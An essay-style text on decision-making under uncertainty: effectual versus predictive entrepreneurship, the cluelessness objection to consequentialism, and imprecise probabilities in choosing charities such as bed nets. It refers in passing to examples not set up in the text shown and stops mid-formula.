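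The study can be more informative than the stall if the stall is a poor imitation of the shop. If weekend visitors reveal little about weekday trade, and the stall gives the right answer only 70% of the time, the trial is worth £720, which is less than it costs. Other ventures, such as a railway, cannot be tried on a small scale.

The stall may also change the shop's prospects. Suppose the manager of a nearby office eats there and promises to order lunch for the staff every weekday, which raises the shop's chance of success to 60%. Opening the shop then has an expected gain of £6,600, £4,200 more than before. The promise is therefore worth more than a perfect forecast, which would only help the cook decide whether to open.

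Affordable loss is less satisfactory as a rule on its own. If the cook can afford to lose £1,500, the rule permits the stall, but it also permits spending £1,500 on lottery tickets. It forbids the shop even if the shop is 95% likely to succeed. The cook also needs at least a rough idea of what each project might bring in.

Expected utility can account for much of the caution. So far the example has treated every pound as equally valuable, but losing most of one's savings usually hurts more than an equal gain helps. Suppose each doubling of savings is worth the same to the cook, so utility is the logarithm of wealth. Opening the shop at once is then as good as having £8,300 for certain, which is worse than doing nothing. Buying the study for £1,000 first is as good as having £10,200, and running the stall first is as good as having £12,000. A cook who maximises expected utility would therefore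 start with the stall rather than risk £6,000 immediately, much as an effectual founder would.

### Teaching founders to test predictions

Some of the best evidence for prediction comes from four randomised trials with 759 firms, which Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) report in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*. They ran the trials in Milan, Turin and London between 2016 and 2019. Most of the firms were start-ups, though the London trial also included established small businesses.

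Every founder received free training in tools such as customer interviews, surveys and experiments. Instructors taught the treatment group to use these tools scientifically, by stating a theory of why the business should work, deriving predictions from it, testing them and revising the plan. The control group could use the same tools however they liked. One founder in the treatment group, who sold electronics, thought customers wanted a solution to their problem, not technical details. The founder tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and these sold much better than cards advertised in the ordinary way.

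The training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to close their project during the trial, and they closed about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. Founders in the treatment group were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one major change of course, meaning a new kind of customer or a new offer to customers, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Their firms earned about €7,000 more on average.

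The effect on whether firms closed is fairly certain. With 759 firms, a simple comparison of the two groups has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and the effect is nearly three times that. The effect on revenue is much less certain, although the reported p-value is 0.03. Many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a simple comparison has a standard error of about €6,000, nearly as large as the effect.

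Results also changed as the sample grew. In the first trial, with 116 start-ups, founders in the treatment group changed course 19 times and the other founders 11 times, according to Leaderonomics' *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?*. The three later trials found no general increase. *Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli, 2024) reports an experiment with 261 founders in which the effect on performance depended on how settled their business models already were.

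Closing more often is good only if the right firms close. A founder who abandons a hopeless idea saves months of work, but the trials could not show how the businesses that closed would have done had they stayed open. The higher revenue is some reassurance that the right ones closed.

Both groups in these trials could run small experiments, so the trials don't compare forecasting with acting. They suggest that a founder learns more from an experiment after stating what result to expect. Before the first weekend, the cook with the stall could write down how many lunches a day would justify renting the shop. Without that figure, the cook could easily blame a disappointing month on the weather.

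### A direct comparison

One of the researchers, Danilo Messinese, did test effectuation directly. His *Essays on predictive and non-predictive strategies* (2022) describes an online trial in Italy that randomly assigned 308 start-ups to scientific training, effectual training or a control course, each with 24 hours of teaching. Founders in the effectual group learned to set an affordable loss, seek early commitments and make use of surprises.

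Two of the start-ups show the difference. The founder of Talia planned an online marketplace for sustainable Italian fashion. She tested her assumptions and gave up after finding that young customers searched for such clothes less than she had expected and that many small brands preferred to sell through their own websites. The founder of Kora wanted to sell tailor-made swimwear. She set a limit on her losses and persuaded her aunt to sew a collection and an influencer to promote it, but failed to sell it. Potential customers criticized the idea harshly, but she carried on within her limit and eventually launched the business, which was still operating when Messinese wrote.

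Effectual founders were 9.2 percentage points less likely to close than scientific founders. The differences in timing were about five weeks. Scientific founders earned around €3,500 more than effectual founders, who earned about the same as the control group.

This is weak evidence against effectuation. With about 100 firms in each group, a simple comparison of closures has a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points, so chance could account for the gap. Messinese reports a much smaller margin of error, but calculated it by grouping firms by instructor, and there were only four instructors. The trainers had also encouraged effectual founders to continue despite bad news, so the founders' persistence partly reflects their training. Data collection lasted about a year, during the pandemic, and a business that grows through partnerships may need longer. Messinese's supervisors, Gambardella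 and Camuffo, had developed the scientific training.

### Effectuation and performance

Reviews covering more firms have mixed results. *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined data on 9,897 new ventures and found that three of the principles were associated with better performance. *The impact of decision-making styles* (2022) pooled 31 studies and found that both effectuation and prediction correlated positively with performance. *Effectuation and Causation Decision-Making* analyzed 12 studies and found an overall effect of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The effectiveness of effectuation* (2021) calls the evidence on performance "scattered and controversial".

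Correlations cannot settle the matter, because a successful firm attracts more partners even if they contribute nothing to its success. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Striking the balance* that researchers also disagree about whether the two approaches are substitutes or work better together.

In 2015 the management scholar Richard Arend and two colleagues criticised effectuation as too loosely specified to test properly. The think-aloud study illustrates the problem. It counted remarks about costs as a sign of reasoning by affordable loss, but a founder seeking the highest expected return would ask about costs too. It also counted choosing several groups of customers as a sign of chasing expected return, though someone might choose several to spread the risk. The task included no unexpected events, so it could not test whether experts make better use of surprises.

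Success and failure can both seem to fit the theory. If the cook's stall leads to a thriving catering firm, the cook has made good use of surprises, and if it fails, the loss was affordable. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance which choices an effectual founder would make and a predictive one would not.

### A rival to expected utility, or a way of pursuing it

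On one reading, effectuation replaces expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires a list of outcomes and a value for each. An effectual founder starts with neither, because future partners will help decide what the firm is for. In an abstract published by Newswise, Sarasvathy contrasts testing hypotheses, which takes markets as given, with obtaining commitments that help create them. If the market doesn't exist yet and the founder's goals are still open, the founder may have no definite expected utility to estimate.

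On the other reading, effectuation is a decision procedure, and expected utility remains the standard for judging it. Expected utility uses the probability of each outcome given the act, so it can account for an act that changes the odds, such as securing the office's lunch order. The stall provides information, and its small size preserves option value. Starting from the means at hand also saves the effort of searching through every possible business, as Simon's satisficing does.

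Even the effectual founders' persistence can make sense in these terms. In Messinese's model, a founder should commit if the probability of success is above

loss if it fails / (gain if it succeeds + loss if it fails)

For the cook's shop, the threshold is 6,000/21,000, or about 29%. If a landlord let the cook rent by the week, so that failure would cost only £1,500, the threshold would fall to 1,500/16,500, or about 9%. A founder who has limited the possible loss can therefore reasonably continue after news that should make someone with more at stake give up. But enough bad news would bring the probability of success below any threshold, so even this founder has reason to pay attention to it.

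The second reading seems to me to explain nearly everything sensible in effectuation. The cook's goals can change without incoherence. A cook who planned a takeaway but turns to catering because customers keep asking for it has learned something. The calculation does leave out possibilities the cook hasn't thought of, and finding them is another reason to explore.

Affordable loss can cause a more serious inconsistency if the founder keeps resetting it, so the limit has to cover the whole venture. A cook who decides each month that another £800 is affordable will have lost £9,600 after a year, without ever agreeing to risk nearly all the savings. Berliner's chess program made the same kind of mistake when it gave up one piece after another to postpone a loss.

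A consequentialist must also count what other people stand to lose. Early partners share the founder's risk, and a loss the founder can afford may ruin a supplier who has bought machinery for the job.

The cook can learn a lot by opening a stall, because customers respond quickly and a failed stall does little damage. After eight weekends, the cook will know a good deal about the demand for lunch this year, but very little about whether the nearby offices will still be open in ten years.

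## A life spared: remote effects about which nothing is known

The cook could learn about the market by selling lunches, but some effects of an act lie so far ahead that no trial or measurement could reveal them before the choice. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes a story about such effects that the philosopher James Lenman told in 2000. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone in it except Angie, a pregnant woman hiding in a house that is about to burn. He lets her live on a whim, and two thousand years later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler.

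If an act is right or wrong because of its actual results, perhaps Richard should have killed her. People who save a life today know no more about the next two thousand years than he did.

If about a hundred generations separate Angie from Hitler, his family tree has 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation. That is far more than the number of people alive then, so the same people must each fill many places. Shiller concludes that most people of that era who had any twentieth-century descendants were, like Angie, ancestors of Hitler. By the same reasoning, Angie was probably also an ancestor of many of the people who fought him.

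### Small acts and later births

An act can change who exists later without saving or ending a life. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both people arrive everywhere at slightly different times, and they delay or hurry the people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, leads a different life and has different children. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation.

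The lives of those two possible children will probably differ in value by far more than one safe road crossing is worth. Cowen argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that only a few individuals need to matter, in response to the objection that individuals hardly affect the course of history, as Tolstoy suggested even of Napoleon. If a small act today changes whether someone like Hitler or Lenin is born, the world will be very different even if most of the act's other effects fade.

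### Neither fading nor cancelling

G. E. Moore had already seen the difficulty in 1903. He tentatively suggested that an act's effects might become negligible after enough time, because later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act one chooses. Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), reads Moore's whole discussion as a warning, since he thought that nobody had shown the assumptions behind practical ethics to be true.

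J. J. C. Smart was more confident in 1973, comparing remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond, which soon approach zero. He said that without this assumption nobody could know what to do. Needing the assumption is a reason to hope it is true, but it isn't evidence for it. The comparison also doesn't fit changes in who is born, which multiply over the generations.

Large good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel completely, and Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show why. Suppose an act has n later effects, and each is equally likely to make the world better or worse by 1 unit, independently of the others. The standard deviation of their total is √n, so with a million effects it is 1,000. Nearly all the effects cancel, but the remainder is typically hundreds of times as large as a near-term gain of 1 unit.

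### Lenman's argument

Lenman used these facts to argue that consequentialism is false. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, sets out the argument in steps, which come down to these:

1. Acts that change who exists usually have enormous consequences that nobody can foresee, and so do the acts that lead to them.
2. Many of the most serious moral choices change who exists, and a great many trivial acts lead to others that do.
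3. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, then people can hardly ever tell whether such acts are right.
6. Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust changed who exists on a vast scale. If consequentialism is true, people can hardly tell whether it was wrong.
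7. People can tell that it was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

A consequentialist who judges acts by their expected results will reject step 4. Lenman answered that the only reason to judge acts this way would be that doing so leads to better actual results, and nobody can know that it does over the long run. The MIT notes suggest that expected results could instead be what makes an act right, since that may better reflect what morality is about. On that view, judging acts by their expected results doesn't require evidence that doing so leads to better actual results.

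If Lenman's argument works, it also threatens most of consequentialism's rivals, because most moral theories give consequences some weight and so have to deal with the remote ones. Lenman proposed that people who aren't consequentialists should ordinarily not treat consequences they can't foresee as a moral concern. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, tests this proposal with an imagined box from the gods. Opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody can tell which. The person holding the box has no reason to open it or to leave it shut, but it would be monstrous not to care what happens.

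### Aiming well and succeeding

Ten years before Lenman's paper, Norcross (1990) described how someone could act sensibly under this kind of ignorance in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*. A dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. A coin toss, whose result the visitor will never learn, determines whether another prisoner, Jones, gets the same fate as Smith or the opposite one. Choosing life for Smith gives an expected 1 + ½ = 1.5 survivors and choosing death gives ½, so the visitor should obviously choose life.

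If another coin links Wilson's fate to Smith's in the same way, the expected number of survivors is 2 if Smith is spared and 1 if he is condemned. Sparing Smith is still the better choice, although there is now a 1 in 4 chance that both coins landed the wrong way and sparing him saves fewer people. Norcross thinks the choice would be just as clear with seven million other prisoners. If each has a separate coin, the chance that sparing Smith saves more people than condemning him is only about 50.015%, but the expected gain is still one life, Smith's.

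The same method applies to remote effects. Suppose one act has a known near advantage of 1 over another, and the remote difference between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The expected gain from choosing the first act is 1 + 0 = 1. The first act turns out better if the remote difference is above −1, which has a probability of about 50.04% if the difference is normally distributed.

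An agent who follows expected utility here picks the better act hardly more often than someone tossing a coin. But following expected utility doesn't guarantee a high rate of success. The council was right to fund the vaccination drive even though the drive would probably save no one. The case for maximizing expected value is that no other way of choosing, based on the same information, has a better expected result. An agent who always took the act with the worse near results would have an expected loss of 1 each time, and would be wrong very slightly more often.

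Lenman objected that the near advantage is tiny compared with the remote effects, so it can be only an extremely weak reason. In an example that Cowen discusses, commanders must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better, but they have no military reason to prefer either. They know that landing at one will break a dog's leg. Lenman found it hard to believe that the dog should settle a decision on which the future of civilisation may depend.

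The forum post replies that a reason's strength depends on how much the outcome it concerns matters, however much else is at stake. The dog's leg is a weak reason because it matters much less than a war, and it would be equally weak if nothing else were at stake. If the commanders know nothing that distinguishes the beaches, sparing the dog has no downside they could have predicted.

Cowen suspects that the example is persuasive instead because people often judge two complicated options to be roughly equal, and a small improvement to one doesn't make it clearly better. Someone who can't rank Mozart and Beethoven still won't be able to if a lovely two-minute piano piece by Beethoven turns up. This describes commanders who have weighed tides, guns and roads and found strong considerations on both sides, but not commanders who have no basis for choosing.

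### The principle of indifference

The calculation above assumed that the remote difference had a mean of 0. To justify that assumption, a consequentialist needs some version of the principle of indifference. According to this principle, if someone's evidence favours none of several mutually exclusive possibilities over the others, they should give each the same probability.

Suppose that helping the old lady and walking past could lead to two different futures, worth V₁ and V₂, and that nobody knows which act leads to which. If each pairing has probability ½, the expected remote difference between helping and walking past is

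½(V₁ − V₂) + ½(V₂ − V₁) = 0

This is true however large the gap between V₁ and V₂. But if someone gave a probability of 0.9 to the pairing in which helping leads to the worse future, the remote effects would determine whether helping was the better choice. Without a principle of indifference, nobody could say that this person had made a mistake.

Lenman, like many philosophers, rejected the principle of indifference because it gives conflicting answers when people divide up the possibilities differently. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you might give red a probability of 1/2, since the cover is either red or not, or you might list ten colours and give red 1/10. The problem also arises with quantities. Suppose a car took between one and two hours to drive 60 miles. If every time is equally likely, the chance that the journey took less than an hour and twenty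 minutes is 1 in 3. But a journey that short means an average speed above 45 miles an hour, and if every speed between 30 and 60 is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 2.

Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of ½. Medical researchers reason similarly when they start a drug trial with a "flat" prior, which treats the drug's possible effects as equally likely. A person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice based on the trial.

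She thinks the old lady's case is clearly one where the principle applies. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. (In complex cluelessness, which the bed nets raise, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.)

Nobody has yet stated the restricted principle precisely, as Greaves admits. Elinor Mason argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that it has no independent defence, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. The forum post tries to avoid the principle by shifting the burden of proof. It holds that a sceptic's imagining terrible descendants is no reason to lower the estimate of one life saved, unless such descendants are more likely if the child lives.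 That is a fair reply, but an agent who leaves remote effects out of an expected value has in effect set the difference in remote effects between the options to zero. The agent still needs a reason to choose zero over any other number, and the symmetry between the stories is the best reason available.

The symmetry is rarely perfect. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that someone who helps the old lady is more likely to be friends with her five years later, or to have fallen in love with her son. He therefore proposes a looser test, under which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable results would be systematically and substantially better. This test fits ordinary cases better. Passing it doesn't guarantee that the expected remote difference is exactly zero, but a small near-term gain can still decide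 between the acts if that difference is smaller than the gain.

Friederich also explains why most such cases seem harmless. The old lady's crossing leads to a particular child's birth only because of countless other details of that day, each just as necessary. A cause like this is sensitive, meaning that it would not have had the same effect in slightly different circumstances. Smoking is a much less sensitive cause of lung cancer, because it causes cancer in many kinds of people and circumstances. Effects that depend on so many accidents give no reason to expect good from one act rather than the other.

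Lenman's own story is harder for the principle of indifference to handle than the case of the old lady. The possibility that sparing Angie leads to a tyrant is matched by the possibility that killing her does, perhaps because someone else's descendants take the place of hers. But sparing people also tends to leave more people alive in the next generation, and no opposite tendency matches that one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* goes further, arguing that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails altogether. The distinction does seem to be one of degree, since most acts have some systematic effects as well as random ones. Some acts could still be close enough to symmetrical for the difference to be negligible.

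### Patterns, large stakes and scepticism

Burch-Brown's answer to Lenman is statistical. Even if nobody can foresee the results of a single act, some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. A casino can similarly predict its takings over a year without being able to predict one roll of the dice. People can therefore have good reason to adopt strategies based on these patterns, such as a rule, a character trait or a habit of maximising expected utility.

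Suppose someone faces the earlier choice many times and always takes the near gain of 1. If every choice had its own independent remote difference, with a standard deviation of 1,000, it would take four million choices to make a good total 98% likely. But all the choices affect the same future. One act is enough to change who is born, and further acts replace one unknown history with another, which needn't make the gap in value any wider. If the standard deviation stays at 1,000 while the near gains add up, 2,000 choices are enough. (The 1,000 is only an illustration. If two histories typically differ by the value of a billion lives, one person's habits will hardly affect the odds, though a whole society's might.)

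Repetition helps only if the remote effects average out to zero. If each choice also had an expected remote loss of 2, the law of large numbers would make harm reliable, with a bad total 98% likely after 2,000 choices. Burch-Brown says that applying the law requires assuming that events have an underlying probability distribution, and that it is hard to specify when small influences cancel out, as they do with dice. Records of past behaviour can support this assumption over decades, but not over the two thousand years between Richard and Hitler. The statistical answer therefore still depends on indifference about the most remote effects.

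Cowen argues that very large near effects should count whatever happens in the long run. If someone is about to set off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, we should stop them, even though doing so will change who is born and might lead to another Hitler. That is surely right, but Burch-Brown objects that larger acts may also have larger hidden consequences. If the near gain is a million and the standard deviation of the remote effects is a billion, the chance of choosing the better act is again 50.04%. Cowen's stronger point is that the bomb would probably make the long run worse too, by encouraging further attacks. This gives us some evidence about the remote effects, so the case is not one of simple cluelessness.

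Cowen also notes that the future may be short. If an asteroid destroyed the earth soon, only the near effects would matter. He says this possibility should decide the choice if everything else is incalculable. But leaving out the incalculable cases treats them as neutral, which is the assumption in dispute.

In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Nobody can prove they aren't dreaming, yet few philosophers conclude there is no world outside the mind. Likewise, our ignorance of remote consequences should be no reason to deny that consequences are what matter. The comparison defends consequentialism as a criterion of rightness. It is less useful to someone deciding what to do, because most people are confident they aren't dreaming, whereas huge remote effects almost certainly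 exist.

### Whether anything would have followed

So far, the discussion has assumed that one of the two acts would have better results, even if nobody can tell which. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is any such fact. Suppose you help the old lady instead of going to the pub. If you had gone to the pub, the next coin tossed there might have landed either way, so Hájek thinks it is not true that it would have landed heads, and not true that it wouldn't have. Who gets conceived is also a matter of chance, so on his view there is no fact about who would have been born, or about how good the next thousand years would have been.

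Hájek argues that determinism doesn't restore the missing fact. You could have arrived at the pub at many slightly different moments, and each would have led to a different history. Suppose that arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain second would lead to a series of Buddhas and Einsteins, and arriving a millisecond later to a series of Hitlers and Stalins. Even if God told you this, you couldn't time your arrival so precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness and thinks it is worse than cluelessness. Philosophers who believe there is always a fact about what would have happened have to accept an enormous number of basic facts that nothing in the actual world explains.

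If Hájek is right, Hitler's crimes did follow from Richard's mercy, but there is no fact about whether history would have been better if Richard had killed Angie. The claim that an agent has a 50.04% chance of choosing the better act also becomes meaningless, because the act not chosen has no single set of results to compare with the actual ones. The expected gain of 1 can still be calculated, since it depends only on the probabilities of various results given each act. Hájek recommends that consequentialists use such probabilities, whether they are objective chances or based on an agent's evidence.

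Shiller argues that if genuine chance is common, Moore was closer to the truth than his critics allow. An act then leaves open a vast number of possible futures. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle does not change the chance of drawing it afterwards. Chance events between Richard's time and the twentieth century may have had the same effect, so that someone like Hitler was about as likely whatever Richard did.

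In Shiller's argument, the futures that two acts leave open resemble two large random samples from the same population, so they contain nearly the same proportion of wars and democracies. If two single futures differ in value with a standard deviation of 1,000, as in the earlier example, the averages of two random sets of a trillion futures differ with a standard deviation of 1,000/√1,000,000,000,000 = 0.001, which is far smaller than the near gain of 1.

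This would make remote effects negligible as a matter of objective chance, without appealing to ignorance. It depends on the world being chancy and on acts selecting futures as if at random. An act that steadily tends to make later generations richer or more numerous wouldn't select futures that way.

### How much to investigate

In the example with a standard deviation of 1,000, an agent who knew the difference in remote effects could always choose the better act and would gain about 399 on average instead of 1, so perfect information is worth about 398. Lenman called it sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing that an act has no important effects. Both justify the same choice when the agent can learn nothing more, but only the ignorant agent would benefit from more information.

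An investigation would be worth about 3.5, more than three times the near gain, even if it produced a sign whose correlation with the remote difference was only 0.01. But nobody knows of any investigation that would reveal which future dictators depend on an old lady's crossing. Until someone does, the agent should help her across without investigating.

Many effects are unforeseen only because nobody has investigated them. The philosopher Christopher Jay argued in 2020 that this is a problem for consequentialists who are indifferent to effects they can't foresee. An agent may have time to investigate either of two possible results but not both. What the agent ought to do can then depend on which one they happened to investigate, and Jay found this objectionably arbitrary.

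In an invented example, a village is deciding whether to build a mill, which has a near benefit of 1. The mill will also affect the valleys above and below, and in each it is equally likely to do 5 units of good or 5 of harm. It will in fact help the upper valley and harm the lower one, but the villagers don't know this and have time to survey only one. If they survey the upper valley, the expected value of building becomes 1 + 5 = 6, and they should build. If they survey the lower valley, it becomes 1 − 5 = −4, and they shouldn't.

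Forschler (2022) accepts in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance* that obligations can vary in this way, and argues that the variation is harmless. It may simply result from the best strategy available to someone with limited time and knowledge. The mill example supports this. Surveying either valley leads to a gain of 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3, compared with 1 for building without a survey. Each survey is therefore worth 2, and the villagers have no reason to prefer one to the other. If they refused to survey either valley because the choice was arbitrary, they would give up an average gain of 2 to avoid an inconsistency that does them no harm. Chess players are in a similar position when they have time to examine only one of two promising lines, and the move they should play depends on which line they examined.

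Forschler counts reflection and vivid imagination, along with research, as ways of investigating, so the villagers' obligations can depend on what they happen to think about as well as on which valley they visit. A villager who wants the mill can easily cheat by dwelling on the good it might do upstream and never thinking about the farms below. Forschler's defence doesn't cover that villager, who chooses what to think about for the answer it will give rather than for its value in making the decision.

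## A gift of bed nets: remote effects with reasons on both sides

Unlike someone who helps an old lady across the road, someone who pays for bed nets has many ideas about how the act will change the distant future, and those ideas conflict. The Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity, distributes insecticide-treated nets in sub-Saharan Africa at about $4.50 each. Mogensen (2019) reports in *Maximal cluelessness* that the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life this way at about $4,500. Greaves points out that the standard calculation counts only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. A consequentialist also has to count the effects of those children's survival.

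### What the nets might lead to

A child who survives adds one person to the population and may later have children. But parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer of them, and the Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now makes populations smaller. Some of the studies Mogensen cites find that the fall in births offsets the lives saved, while others find that it offsets only some of them. The studies' methods differ so much that it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

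A donor who knew how the population would change would still have to decide whether the change was good. A larger population puts more strain on water, land and wildlife, and eats more farmed animals. (Even a fall in the number of wild animals could be good or bad, depending on what their lives are like.) On the other hand, larger populations have tended to produce more inventions, and some philosophers argue that an extra happy life is good in itself.

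Healthier children may make a country richer, though economists disagree. The nets may also affect politics. Emily Clough argued in 2015 that when foreign donors pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may stop demanding more.

Any of these effects could matter more than the child's life. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, a gift that saves one child does more harm than good if it raises the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10 quadrillion. Nobody could tell whether a gift had raised or lowered the risk by such a small amount.

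### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. There are some reasons to think that giving would tend to have substantially better unforeseeable results and others to think that not giving would, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

The principle of indifference could settle the case of the old lady because every story about the harm of helping her had an exact counterpart about the harm of walking past. The arguments about the nets don't pair up like that. The case that the world has too many people is about resources and wildlife, while the case that it has too few is about inventions and the value of extra lives. Swapping "give" and "don't give" doesn't turn one into the other. A donor could still assign a probability of ½ to each side, but Greaves finds it implausible that people must do so whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.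 Even then, the remote effects would cancel only if the possible good were as large as the possible harm.

Greaves notices the same structure in everyday choices that most people make without feeling paralysed, such as which degree to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. She concludes that donors may be wrong to feel paralysed about charity, or that their unease has some other source. One possible source is the lack of feedback. A student who picks the wrong degree usually finds out within a few years, but a donor will never learn how the nets affected people centuries later.

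### A range of probabilities

A donor with imprecise credences uses a set of probability functions, called a representor, instead of a single one. Suppose the nets do 1 unit of good in the near future, and their remote effect is either 10 units of good or 10 of harm. The evidence allows the good remote effect any probability p from 0.4 to 0.6. Compared with not giving, the total expected utility of giving is

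1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9

This is −1 if p is 0.4 and 3 if p is 0.6. Giving is better if p is above 0.45 and worse if it is below.

The donor now needs a rule for choosing when the options have a range of expected utilities. According to maximality, an option is permissible unless some rival has higher expected utility on every probability function in the representor. The donor may therefore give or not give.

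Greaves worries that this makes the donor no different from Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay because it had no reason to prefer either. But a slightly bigger pile would have settled the donkey's choice, whereas raising the nets' near benefit from 1 to 1.5 only moves the range to −0.5 to 3.5, so the donor may still either give or not give. Maximality doesn't require the donor to give unless the near benefit is more than 2.

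Larger remote effects make a verdict much harder to reach. If they are 10,000 units either way, the gift's expected value ranges from −1,999 to 2,001. Maximality would then require the gift only if every probability in the representor were above 0.49995.

A stricter rule would permit only an option that is best on every function, so it would forbid both giving and not giving. Greaves also considers the view that it is indeterminate whether giving is permissible. She thinks this best captures the donor's discomfort, but it doesn't help the donor choose.

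Maximality can require the donor to commission research. Suppose a study would reveal for certain whether the remote effect was good, and the donor gave only if it was. The expected utility of that plan is 11p, which is between 4.4 and 6.6. It beats giving at once by at least 3.6 and not giving by at least 4.4, so the donor must commission the study if it costs less than 3.6. But suppose the study was right only 60% of the time. If p is 0.6, acting on its result is worth 2.52 and giving at once is worth 3, so the donor may refuse the study even if it is free.

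### How many charities this affects

Mogensen compares donating bed nets with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. In 2013 it let a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The philosopher Peter Singer used the boy's story to argue that donors should give to charities that save lives instead, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

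Mogensen replies that this is true if everything else is equal, but that nearly all the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-term effects. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a reasonable representor will include at least one function that favours the wish. If maximality is correct, a donor who wants only to do the most good may choose either charity. Mogensen expects the same result for the other health charities that GiveWell recommends. The same is probably true of charities that aim to improve the far future, because there is so little evidence that they work.

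Mogensen admits that nobody can prove a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and relies on the intuition that they should be. Maximality is also open to question, because it can permit an option that isn't best on any probability function. A donor who fears that the nets will cause overpopulation would do better to support family planning than to grant wishes. If there were such an alternative for every worry about the nets, a rule that permitted only options that were best on at least one function would exclude Make-A-Wish. Mogensen doubts that the alternatives are reliable enough, since they have uncertain side effects too.

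The conclusion is more modest than it first appears, because Mogensen claims only that nobody has given a good enough reason to reject maximality, not that it is right. Mogensen is also inclined to believe that the usual advice to donors is correct, but we still lack a decision theory that supports this advice without understating the uncertainty.

### The case for a single probability

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people have precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather.

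If your probability of rain is p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars and the second is worth 25p − 10. You will take the first if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so you will never refuse both. But if your probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, maximality allows you to refuse each bet in turn and miss a guaranteed gain.

A donor could make the same mistake. Suppose a second charity also does 1 unit of good in the near future, and its remote effect is always the opposite of the nets'. Each gift has an expected utility between −1 and 3, but the two together do exactly 2 units of good. Maximality lets the donor turn down the nets on Monday and the other charity on Tuesday, and so forgo those 2 units.

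The donor can avoid this by applying maximality to whole plans. Refusing both gifts is worse on every function than making both, so maximality forbids refusing both. As Mogensen notes, the donor must then accept that a series of choices can be irrational even if each is permissible by itself. The donor must also know on Monday that the second charity will ask on Tuesday.

With a single probability, the donor would have a verdict on the nets, consistent preferences and a definite value for research. In the example, a perfect study would be worth between 3.6 and 4.95, depending on p. But Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, object that the verdict could then depend on whether some remote catastrophe had a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻¹⁶, and people can't judge such differences. *Should you go with your best guess?* adds that the record of precise forecasts in fields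 such as geopolitics is little guide to how precise to be in unfamiliar ones, and that disliking how much maximality permits is no reason to change one's beliefs.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* takes the opposite side and, like Dorsey, compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism, which would leave people with hardly any beliefs. The comparison is a fair defence of acting on one's best judgement, but it assumes that the donor has a best judgement about the nets' remote effects, and a donor who picks 0.5 just to complete the calculation doesn't have one.

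### Deciding how to decide

Thorstad and Mogensen then ask how a donor should choose, rather than which act is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models, including models of the far future for projects meant to affect it. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide, if possible, and otherwise compare a few options using simple models. Either donor should judge health charities mainly by their short- and medium-term results, which favours the nets over the wishes.

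They give two reasons for using simple rules. The first is that thinking takes effort, which a small decision may not justify. The second is that simple models sometimes predict better. Someone who predicts how long cars will last from their make and design may do worse after adding the driver's weight. The expected squared error of a model's predictions is

irreducible error + bias² + variance

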